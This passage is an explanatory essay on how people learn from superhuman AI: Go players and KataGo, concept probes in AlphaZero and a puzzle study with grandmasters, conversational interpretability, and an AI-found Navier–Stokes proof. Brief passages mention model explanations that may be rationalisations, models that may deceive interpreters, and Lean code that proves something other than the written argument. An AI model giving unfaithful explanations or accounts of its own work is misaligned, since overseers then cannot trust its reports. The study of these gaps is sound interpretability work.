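The strongest professionals took up the new patterns most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. According to Choi and colleagues, this is because programs rate moves without giving reasons, so a player needs great skill to understand the purpose of a pattern and know how to continue from it.

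That is plausible, but the figures don't show it. In 2003 the same ten patterns made up 4.0% and 2.5% of play in the two groups, so their share rose by 63 percentage points in the top group and by 50 in the bottom group. Most of the rise was common to both groups, and expertise can explain at most the 13-point difference. A player can also copy an eight-move pattern without understanding it. Top players may spend more time with programs, or have more to lose if they fall behind.

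A better test would be how well players reply when an opponent leaves the pattern. Those who understand the pattern should reply better than those who have only memorised it. Shin and colleagues examined such replies for all players together. Comparing the replies of strong and weak professionals would test the explanation directly.

In 2021, however, Choi and the same three colleagues had found that younger players improved most, and suggested that they were more open to the new programs and better able to use them. If the strongest players are also younger on average, some of the apparent effect of skill may be an effect of age. In 2025, the researchers acknowledged that their finding about skill differs from research in which AI mostly helps less skilled workers, and they included their own earlier work in that research.

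The findings can all be true, because adopting a program's patterns is different from playing better. A top player may copy more of the program's openings than a weaker player but improve less, because the top player made fewer mistakes to begin with.

Access to good training also matters. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that women were long shut out of the male circles where the best players trained, and that programs have made training conditions much more favourable for them. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Kim Chae-young, another leading player, says that checking top men's games with a program showed her that the men make mistakes too. These few examples do not measure the effect, but they suggest that a program can help people who lacked good teachers even if it explains nothing.

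### Did it help to see the variations?

Unlike AlphaGo, programs such as Leela Zero let anyone enter their own positions. In an earlier paper, two of the 2023 study's researchers and a third colleague argued that professionals improved when these programs gave them access to the reasoning behind the moves.

Readers of an essay by Henrik Karlsson debated this claim. One objection was that players may have learned to recognise patterns by seeing huge numbers of sequences, without learning any reasons. A commenter replied that the two accounts are compatible if "reasoning" just means the variations. A player who wonders why an obvious move is bad can enter it and see how the program refutes it, and each refutation is also another example to learn from.

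The reply seems right, but it makes the original claim much weaker. A refutation shows that a move fails in this position, but it doesn't give the player a rule for the next position. The timing can't settle the matter either, because the open programs brought several changes at once: they showed variations, rated the players' own moves, and were available as opponents at any hour.

The same commenter thought Karlsson had misread a graph when he wrote that the weakest professionals were soon better than the strongest had been before AI. The averages in the large studies do not support a claim that strong, because if professionals as a group close 31% of their gap to a program, the weakest can still be far behind the best players of 2015.

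All these studies compare the profession before and after a date. They have no comparison group of similar professionals who did not use programs, so they cannot rule out other changes in the same years as the cause. The programs are still by far the most likely cause, because the quality of moves was flat for a long time and then rose suddenly. It is much harder to say how the programs caused the rise, since better understanding, better memory and more practice against strong opponents would all raise the average quality of moves.

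### Following the blue spot

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning. He follows the blue spot that marks the program's suggested move and rearranges the stones to try to understand it. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says in the article that Griffin reprints. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours doing this.

Shin Jin-seo is nicknamed "Shintelligence" because his moves resemble a program's. According to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go), 37.5% of his moves matched the program's choice, against an average of 28.5% for all players. So Shin, the best human player, still chose a different move more than 60% of the time.

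These rates are easy to misread. Shin and colleagues found a 40% match rate for professionals since 1950, which is higher than Shin Jin-seo's, although most of those players never saw a superhuman program. The rate must therefore depend on which program is the standard, how long it searches and which part of the game is counted. A match also doesn't show understanding, since some moves are obvious to everyone. When two moves are about equally good, a player may lose nothing by choosing the one the program didn't.

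The players say they do not understand all of KataGo's moves. Kim Chae-young had to abandon much of what she had learned and says the program seems to think "in a higher dimension". She learns from it less by reasoning through each move than by developing a gut feeling. Nam says top players can imitate the moves but have not yet been able to deduce general principles behind them.

A gut feeling can still be knowledge. It may let a player choose well in a new position, which would count as transfer. But it is hard to pass on, and a player who has only the feeling can't easily notice when it no longer applies.

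Ryu Dong-wan trains about 30 young players who hope to turn professional. In an interview with the Korean newspaper 경향신문, *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*, he says students need to understand why a program's move works instead of memorising it. Otherwise, he warns, they may only be able to solve problems they already know. One of his students, aged 17, calls the program's moves model answers and thinks the important thing is to grasp the concept and apply it.

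### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, ten years after Lee's match with AlphaGo, Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. With that lead, a program estimated his chance of winning at 99%, assuming both sides played equally well from then on.

Shin had chosen the handicap himself. He thought that nobody could beat the program in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. But according to The Korea Times, many experts would have considered a single win a success, and some analysts thought people might need six stones. Shin had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker versions with less time.

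Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while he was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. In the first game, Shin used more than three hours, while KataGo can have used at most about 41 minutes for its roughly 123 moves. The limit probably did not weaken KataGo much, since Shin said that 20 seconds was enough for it to find its preferred move every time.

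In game one, on 17 July, Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo's second move placed a stone at an unusual distance from one of his. A person would normally have played closer or extended along the side. Shin thought the move might have been a mistake worth about one point, but he told Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless".

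Shin stayed ahead after the surprise until his 103rd move. He then tried to split two groups of white stones in a fight along the lower side, and the estimated chances turned in KataGo's favour for the first time. KataGo went on to capture five stones in a corner. Shin resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points behind. He later said he had been shaken because he believed nobody could recover against a program after falling behind once.

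In game two, on 19 July, KataGo invaded a corner early, and Shin steered the game into a 53-move pattern that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". He could have ended it sooner but chose a more complicated version. According to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, the players finished it in about five minutes, or around six seconds per move. At that speed, Shin must have known most of it by heart.

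The pattern settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin later departed from his plan to avoid fighting. After checking that he had enough time to calculate the consequences, he cut a large white group in two with his 102nd move. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves, having lost about 14 points of his initial lead.

In game three, on 21 July, KataGo opened differently, and Shin concentrated on securing territory. His estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves and took the match 2–1.

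### Skill and understanding

The match is better evidence of Shin's skill than of what the whole profession has learned, and three games are few even for judging his skill. A player with a one-in-three chance in each game would win at least two of three about 26% of the time. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. The commentator Park Jeong-sang thinks that without ten years of learning from programs, winning would have been difficult even with three stones. He may be right, but no top player of 2016 faced a program of this strength with a handicap, so there is no earlier result for comparison.

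Memory helped Shin in the second game, but he could not have known when to use the pattern from memory alone. He had to see that a shorter contest favours the player who is already ahead, a reason that anyone can understand and apply elsewhere. He calculated the cut at move 102 himself. Like the grandmasters who run out of prepared moves, he had to rely on his own judgement once the pattern ended.

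He also took advantage of how KataGo plays when it is behind. In 서울신문's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), an interview with a Seoul newspaper a week after the match, he explained that the program plays only the move it rates best. A strong human player who is losing will often set traps or take desperate risks. Shin had noticed that KataGo does not, so he could defend his lead without fearing a gamble. KataGo probably plays this way because a program's search evaluates moves against good replies, so a trap that a strong opponent would avoid is rated as a bad move.

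Shin thought this plan had worked in the third game but was less sure about the second. The plan required him to predict how KataGo would behave when behind, which is a form of understanding the program, but he did not need to know why each of its moves was good. This understanding did not help him foresee the strange second move in game one. He also did not need to exploit the blind spot that researchers have found in KataGo, and news reports of the match describe ordinary, strong play.

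In the same interview, Shin said that top players memorise most of the blue spots, and that those who make the moves their own get the best results. His second game shows how hard that is. Late in the middle game he was seven or eight points ahead, but he could only guess at his lead, so he chose forceful moves when safer ones would have been enough. KataGo displays the lead whenever he studies with it, but after years of daily practice he still could not reliably read it from the board.

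## Can ideas be found inside a model and taught to grandmasters?

Go professionals see a program's moves and estimates and have to guess at any ideas behind them. Researchers at DeepMind had access to AlphaZero's network, so they could look for ideas inside it. They began with concepts that chess players already knew. Later they searched for concepts that players might not know and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

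### Reading a human concept off the network

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) asked whether it had still developed anything like human chess concepts. AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers of calculation, each of which produces 16,384 numbers called activations.

A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a concept from one layer's activations. It multiplies each activation z by a weight w, then adds up the results and a constant b:

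w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The researchers computed Stockfish 8's king-safety score in 100,000 positions from human games. They looked for the weights that brought the formula closest to those scores, with a penalty on large weights so that the formula would rely on only a few activations. Then they tested it on 30,000 other positions. They did not change AlphaZero's network. A formula this simple can't work out king safety from the board, so if it predicts the scores well, the network must already have computed most of what it needs.

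The researchers probed for the parts of Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, at every layer and at many stages of training. For comparison, they ran probes on the board description alone and on the untrained network, and tested whether probes could predict random numbers in place of a concept. The probes could not predict the random numbers anywhere, and most of the interesting concepts were hard to predict without a trained network.

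Many concepts were easy to find in a trained network. In the study's preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that after 64,000 of a million training steps, probes could predict Stockfish's overall score from the tenth layer onwards with an r² above 0.75, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always giving the average. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network apparently looks at least one move ahead even without its search. Probes never clearly detected some other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

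Before seeing the study's other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, studied games between versions of AlphaZero saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which Kramnik thought valued the pieces only crudely. Against the 64,000-step version, it lost 79 games and won one. Kramnik attributed this mainly to king safety, because the 32,000-step version underestimated attacks and long-term sacrifices. The 128,000-step version was much better at evaluating which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

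The measurements support his interpretation, an independent check that few interpreters of a machine's games get. When the researchers tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts, material (the pieces each side has left) mattered after only 2,000 training steps. King safety and mobility did not gain much weight until about 32,000 steps.

### Why a readable concept may go unused

A successful probe shows that a concept can be predicted from a network's activations, but the probe may be relying on a different feature that correlates with the concept. In a hypothetical example, a network might represent how many attacking pieces the opponent has left but have no separate representation of king safety. Kings tend to be safer when few attackers remain, so a probe for king safety would still do fairly well, even on new positions.

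A network can also contain a concept that has little influence on its output. Stockfish's "imbalance" term adjusts the value of pieces based on the combinations they form. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of its 20 layers, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation. The network may use it for an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or it may be a by-product.

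To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers would have to change the concept and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is hard in chess. Suppose the opponent can capture a queen that is shielding its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety would also put the king in check, which would change other concepts too. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but this might put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output might then be meaningless.

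Even a strong preference in the network's output may not reflect anything about chess. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's main choices on the third move are to bring out a knight (the Berlin Defence) or to push a rook's pawn against White's bishop. Many players now consider them equally good. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at its first impression, before any search:

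| Training run | Berlin Defence | Rook's pawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

An interpreter who had access only to the second network might have written a convincing account of why the Berlin Defence is better, and the same interpreter might have argued the opposite with access only to the first. In either case, the interpreter would have been explaining a preference that arose by accident in training.

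Human concepts also seem to cover only part of what such networks compute. McGrath and colleagues found that most of their probes stopped improving after about the tenth layer, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing things that nobody had tested for. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but the network may still hold the human concepts in a form that the paper's method can't read.

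### What only the machine knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that had no human name. They write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. Probes can find only the overlap, M∩H, because a person has to define each concept first. The team wanted to find M−H, what only the machine knows, and they give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example.

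To check whether there was anything to find, they first ran 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions the activations varied in. If one activation always equalled twice another, the two would count as a single direction. In layer 19, the activations varied in 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, about 5% fewer. In the layer that suggests moves, the numbers were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw descriptions of the positions showed no such difference.

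This is weak evidence for superhuman knowledge. It shows that AlphaZero's games differ from grandmasters' games, but beginners' games might also span some directions that grandmasters' games don't. The researchers therefore needed to find specific concepts and test whether they were useful.

### Finding a concept from two plans

A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, as in a probe. Schut and colleagues had no scores to fit the weights to, so they used AlphaZero's search instead. In each position, the search selects one line of play and rejects others. If the selected line depends on an idea, the activations along it should contain more of that idea than the activations along the rejected lines.

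With z⁺ for the activations after each move of the preferred line, z⁻ for those of a rejected line, and v for the concept vector, the problem is

min ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Making it small forces most weights to zero, so the vector uses few activations. A vector of all zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the calculation also needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

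In an invented example, a layer has only three activations and the minimum gap is 1:

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 0, −1) |
| After the second move | (5, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

The smallest vector that works is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of 1 after both moves. The first activation alone separates the two plans, so the vector's entries for the other two activations are zero. The real problem has thousands of activations, but it is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best answer instead of stopping at a merely good one.

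Two lines from the same position could differ in many accidental ways. The researchers therefore compared the preferred line with several rejected ones, which branched off at different moves, and skipped pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also reversed the inequality in some cases, because a good plan may work by preventing something.

Next they looked for other examples of the concept, positions in which the same vector separated the preferred line from a rejected one. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to White's first row and regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

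### Discarding most of the candidates

Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find complicated ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested each candidate vector in two ways.

For the teaching test, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero as the student. It chose the same move as the finished network in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on a concept's examples learned faster, and after 50 passes through a small set they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This test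 eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

For the novelty test, the researchers asked how well they could rebuild a concept vector v from the main directions in human games, h₁ to hₖ, and from those in AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. They chose the multipliers β and γ to make each error as small as possible:

novelty = min ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

If the human directions leave an error of 0.6 and AlphaZero's an error of 0.4, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if the score was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

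The novelty test depends on which games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use, for example because opponents avoid it, could look new. The score also reflects how AlphaZero's network represents human play, because both sets of games went through that network, and a grandmaster may think about human play differently.

### A bishop that goes the long way round

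One of the surviving concepts produced the queen sacrifice that works only if a black pawn has moved one square. In the puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop directly to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with the pawn in front of the king's rook, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. Black is again to move, and the position differs from the grandmaster's only in that the pawn has advanced one square.

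Black castles, and the players begin exchanging pieces in the centre. White's queen captures a pawn there, and Black moves a knight to open a line from a bishop to the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black takes the queen and White takes the bishop, so White has a knight and a bishop, normally worth six points, for a queen worth nine. White is still better because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king.

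A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice beside its own king several moves later. The grandmaster who studied these puzzles called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept shared by the two puzzles is to use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the placement of pieces. But they admit that this description may miss much of the concept and that the common element isn't obvious. They also measured how the vector relates to concepts that people have already named and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which would apply to many chess plans. So they could locate the concept inside the network and produce examples of it, but they couldn't state it in a sentence that would help a player.

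### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught with examples alone, as chess coaches often do. Their four students were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names Kramnik as one of them, so at least one student already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They had two hours to solve the first set of puzzles. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, without any verbal explanation. Finally, they had two hours to solve a new set on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to the sets, and the players were not told which ones shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

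| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The 2025 version gives the last grandmaster's second score as 7 of 15, probably because of a misprint or a lost puzzle. The improvement of 6 percentage points printed beside it and the 44% in the preprint both fit 7 of 16.

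All four grandmasters improved, but by very different amounts. The overall rise was 21 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9 and a 95% range of about 3 to 39 if every puzzle is treated as independent. Nearly half of the gain came from the grandmaster who started with no correct answers. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40, a rise that could easily be chance. Leaving out the most successful student is unfair to the study, but it shows how much the result depends on one person.

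Schut and colleagues calculated the gain per concept instead. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, equally well on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The researchers report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But the standard error for these results must be at least 0.32, which is the value if five concepts had gains of two puzzles, three had gains of one, three had no change and two had losses of one. The 95% range would then be about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, and it would include zero if a few of the changes were larger. Nobody outside the team can calculate the actual standard error, because the individual answers are private.

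### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even if the improvement was real, the grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may simply have learned that the obvious move in these puzzles is usually wrong. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but reply that top players routinely look for surprising moves anyway and so should be harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but a player who sees AlphaZero pass over the natural move a dozen times in an hour still learns that these puzzles tend to have surprising answers.

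The drops in scores on two concepts may have a similar cause. The researchers suggest that puzzles varied in difficulty, that some concepts were harder to teach, and that players may have overthought. A player who has just learned to distrust natural moves could well reject one that is right. But with four puzzles per concept, a player could also lose a point through bad luck.

The grandmasters had no control group, which would have helped. The student networks did, since some of them trained on random positions. Networks that studied examples of one concept also got better at random positions, and improved more on them than the networks that had trained on random positions. Good examples apparently teach more than the concept they illustrate, and the same may be true for people, which is a reason for caution about the grandmasters' results.

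A better experiment would be to teach each grandmaster half of the concepts and then test every concept. If the players improved equally on the concepts they hadn't studied, they would have learned a general lesson. The researchers would need almost 80 puzzles of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 25% and 46%. That would take a lot of the world champions' time, since they had about ten minutes for each puzzle.

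Another difficulty is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so its move will usually be at least as good as theirs. But when two moves are about equally good, a player could lose a point for choosing the one AlphaZero didn't. The training runs in the Ruy Lopez show that a network can firmly favour one of two equal moves. The researchers published all the puzzles, so anyone can check them with Stockfish.

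Another possible objection is that the grandmasters lacked calculating ability rather than concepts. The preprint acknowledges AlphaZero's advantage in calculation. The bishop manoeuvre makes sense only if the player foresees the queen sacrifice that comes several moves later. A grandmaster who could calculate that far might find the manoeuvre without any new concept, and one who couldn't might miss it even after learning the concept.

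This objection explains the low initial scores better than it explains the improvement, because an hour with AlphaZero's lines would hardly make a grandmaster calculate better. It might teach the player where to look, but that would be useful knowledge about chess. The student networks chose their moves without any search, and they still learned to find AlphaZero's move in new examples. So at least some of these moves can be recognised from the position alone, although a network may recognise patterns that a person can't.

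Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. The study gives some reason to think the best players can learn from AlphaZero through selected examples, but little reason to think they learned these 13 concepts in particular. It also didn't measure whether anyone remembered the ideas a month later or used them in a game.

### Asking the model to teach

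The grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero any questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that future students should be able to try their own moves and see its replies, as Go players already do with open programs. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model itself should teach, in conversation. Been Kim worked on this paper and both AlphaZero studies.

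The proposal is about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. In "agentic interpretability", the model infers what the user knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations without waiting to be asked. The user gradually learns how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods such as probes, which researchers apply to a network from outside.

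Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres. It could then introduce a new concept called, say, "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and answer questions. They report no experiment with such a tutor.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for new words, such as this odd name, because a machine's concept may only partly overlap with any human one, and an existing word would then mislead. A new word can stand for the whole concept, so people don't have to repeat a paragraph of description. The user of CIGOL in the 1980s could replace "p39" with a familiar word, but no familiar word exists for a concept that people don't have yet.

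Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a way to give a language model such words. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, using examples of the concept. They can then use the word to control the model's behaviour and ask the model what the word means. For a word trained on incorrect answers, the model's definition included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

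A definition like this could be a rationalisation, so the researchers test it by putting it into the model's instructions and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes in the intended direction. Some definitions passed even though they contained words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader. Hewitt and colleagues call these words "machine-only synonyms". A definition can therefore work on the model and still teach a person nothing, or something false. To find out whether people understand a definition, researchers would have to test people, as Schut and colleagues did.

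Conversation makes such tests harder. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) objects that the explanation depends on which questions the user asks, so it is hard to reproduce or compare with others. The model's fluent reasons may also be rationalisations. Kim and colleagues anticipated much of this and suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation for other people to check and criticise. This would make explanations easier to compare, but it wouldn't make the reasons more faithful, because the same model writes the summary.

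They also concede that the approach relies on a cooperative model, and recommend inspective methods where a model may be deceptive and the stakes are high. Researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while they change its activations, and checking whether its explanations fit the effects. With a chess tutor, for example, they might strengthen the vector behind "super_chess_37" and see whether the tutor starts choosing the kind of move it had told its student to expect.

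## Who makes a proof found by AI understandable?

People trust a chess engine's evaluation of a move because of the engine's record, since no person can follow the search behind it. In mathematics, an AI system can provide a proof of its answer, and another program can check every step. An expert interpreter therefore has to explain why the answer is true but doesn't have to vouch for it. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs much faster than mathematicians could explain them.

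### Why a checked proof can still be a mystery

The Indian Express illustrates what a proof does using the fact that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Any two even numbers have the form 2m and 2n, and their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. This proves every case at once and shows why the sum is even: both numbers share a factor of 2. A reader who sees this can use the same argument to prove that the sum of two multiples of seven is a multiple of seven.

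Some proofs show that a result is true without showing why. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. As Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts, mathematicians broke the problem into thousands of cases in 1976 and had a computer check each one. Mathematicians now accept the result almost universally, but the list of cases doesn't explain why four colours are enough.

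Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows logically. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

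Lean's kernel checks only that each step is valid, so it doesn't distinguish a routine rearrangement from the idea that solved the problem. The reader has to work out which is which. Lean also can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, so someone has to read the statement and its definitions.

### What digesting a proof involves

Mathematicians have begun to call this work "digesting" a proof. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, the mathematician David Manderscheid takes the word from Fields Medalist Terence Tao and explains it as absorbing a proof, simplifying it and putting it in context.

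A small theorem in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), can serve as an example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and a square one is symmetric if swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. The theorem is that multiplying a symmetric matrix by itself gives a matrix whose diagonal numbers add up to zero or more.

One proof starts by rewriting the matrix in new coordinates, so that every number off the diagonal becomes zero. Another works directly. If the rows are (a, b) and (b, c), the diagonal of the product contains a² + b² and b² + c². Their sum is

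a² + 2b² + c²

which can't be negative, because every term is a square or twice a square.

Someone who compares the two proofs learns that the sum of squares is the key idea and the new coordinates are unnecessary. The short proof also shows where symmetry matters. If the second row is (−b, c), the sum becomes a² − 2b² + c², which can be negative. Writing a quantity as a sum of squares is a standard way to show that it isn't negative, so the reader can connect this theorem with many others. Digesting a research paper means doing the same for an argument with hundreds of steps.

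### The knot theorem of 2021

In an early case, a neural network found a pattern but supplied no proof, and people had to understand the pattern before they could prove anything. A team led by Alex Davies at DeepMind worked with András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, mathematicians at the University of Oxford who study knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians can compute a whole number called the signature from a drawing of the knot. For most knots, the space around the string has a natural geometry, with a volume and other measurements. Nobody knew of a close connection between the signature and this geometry.

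The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did far better than chance, so the two had to be connected. To find which inputs the network relied on, the team measured how much its prediction changed when each input changed slightly. The three inputs with the largest effect all described the shape of the surface just around the string. A network given only those three did about as well.

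The mathematicians combined the three into one number, the slope. The surface around the string is a closed tube. Someone who leaves a short loop around the tube at a right angle and walks straight ahead will eventually meet that loop again. The slope measures how far the walk has wound around the tube in the meantime. The first guess was that twice the signature is close to the slope, with an error limited by the volume:

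|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. The guess agreed with several large collections of knots, but it was false, and the team constructed knots that broke it. These had very short closed paths in the space around the string. The corrected version includes the injectivity radius, which is small when such paths exist:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

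The team proved that, for every hyperbolic knot, twice the signature differs from the slope by at most a fixed multiple of the volume divided by the cube of the injectivity radius.

The mathematicians had learned from the network where to look, and they supplied the formula, the correction and the proof themselves. Lackenby told Live Science in February 2026 that AI is very good at finding links between areas that people wouldn't think to connect. By then AI models were starting to produce proofs, so mathematicians increasingly had to start from a finished proof and work out the idea behind it.

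### A 166-page proof that taught people little

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI answered the question on 8 September 2026 in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The paper proves that, under a smooth outside force, the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. They needed about 88 hours and sent one another 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. The model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a version of the proof in Lean.

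For its article *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, NPR asked mathematicians about the 166-page paper. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that as it stood, a reader couldn't tell the important parts from the routine ones or see how the main idea might be useful elsewhere.

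Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, called the paper terribly written. He was no happier with the results he had rushed out in response, but said their introduction at least had "all the key ideas".

Some of these critics had other grievances. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew about his approach, which the company denies, and Maynard had signed a statement by 25 Fields medallists criticising AI companies. All of them spoke within weeks of the announcement. But they believed the proof was correct, and Gómez-Serrano's complaint is specific enough for anyone in the field to check.

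### The code and the paper do not match

Bastounis and his co-authors compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they gave different arguments. So Lean had verified the theorem but not the paper's proof of it.

They demonstrate how this can happen with an invented exercise, which is to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but this product equals −1. They then asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the code even though the written proof was wrong.

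The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof is in a step that solves a smaller equation. The paper controls the first m derivatives of the solution by using m + 4 derivatives of the given function, while the closest theorem in the code uses m + 5. To see why, think of the given function as a sum of waves with different frequencies k. Each extra derivative improves the estimate by one power of (1 + |k|), and solving the equation costs one power. With four extra derivatives, the paper has to add up terms of size

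1 / (1 + |k|)³

over all frequencies in two dimensions, and that sum is finite. With five, the code adds up fourth powers, which is also fine. Its estimate is weaker than the paper's but evidently strong enough for the final theorem.

In a later step, about pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different method, without using a published result that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

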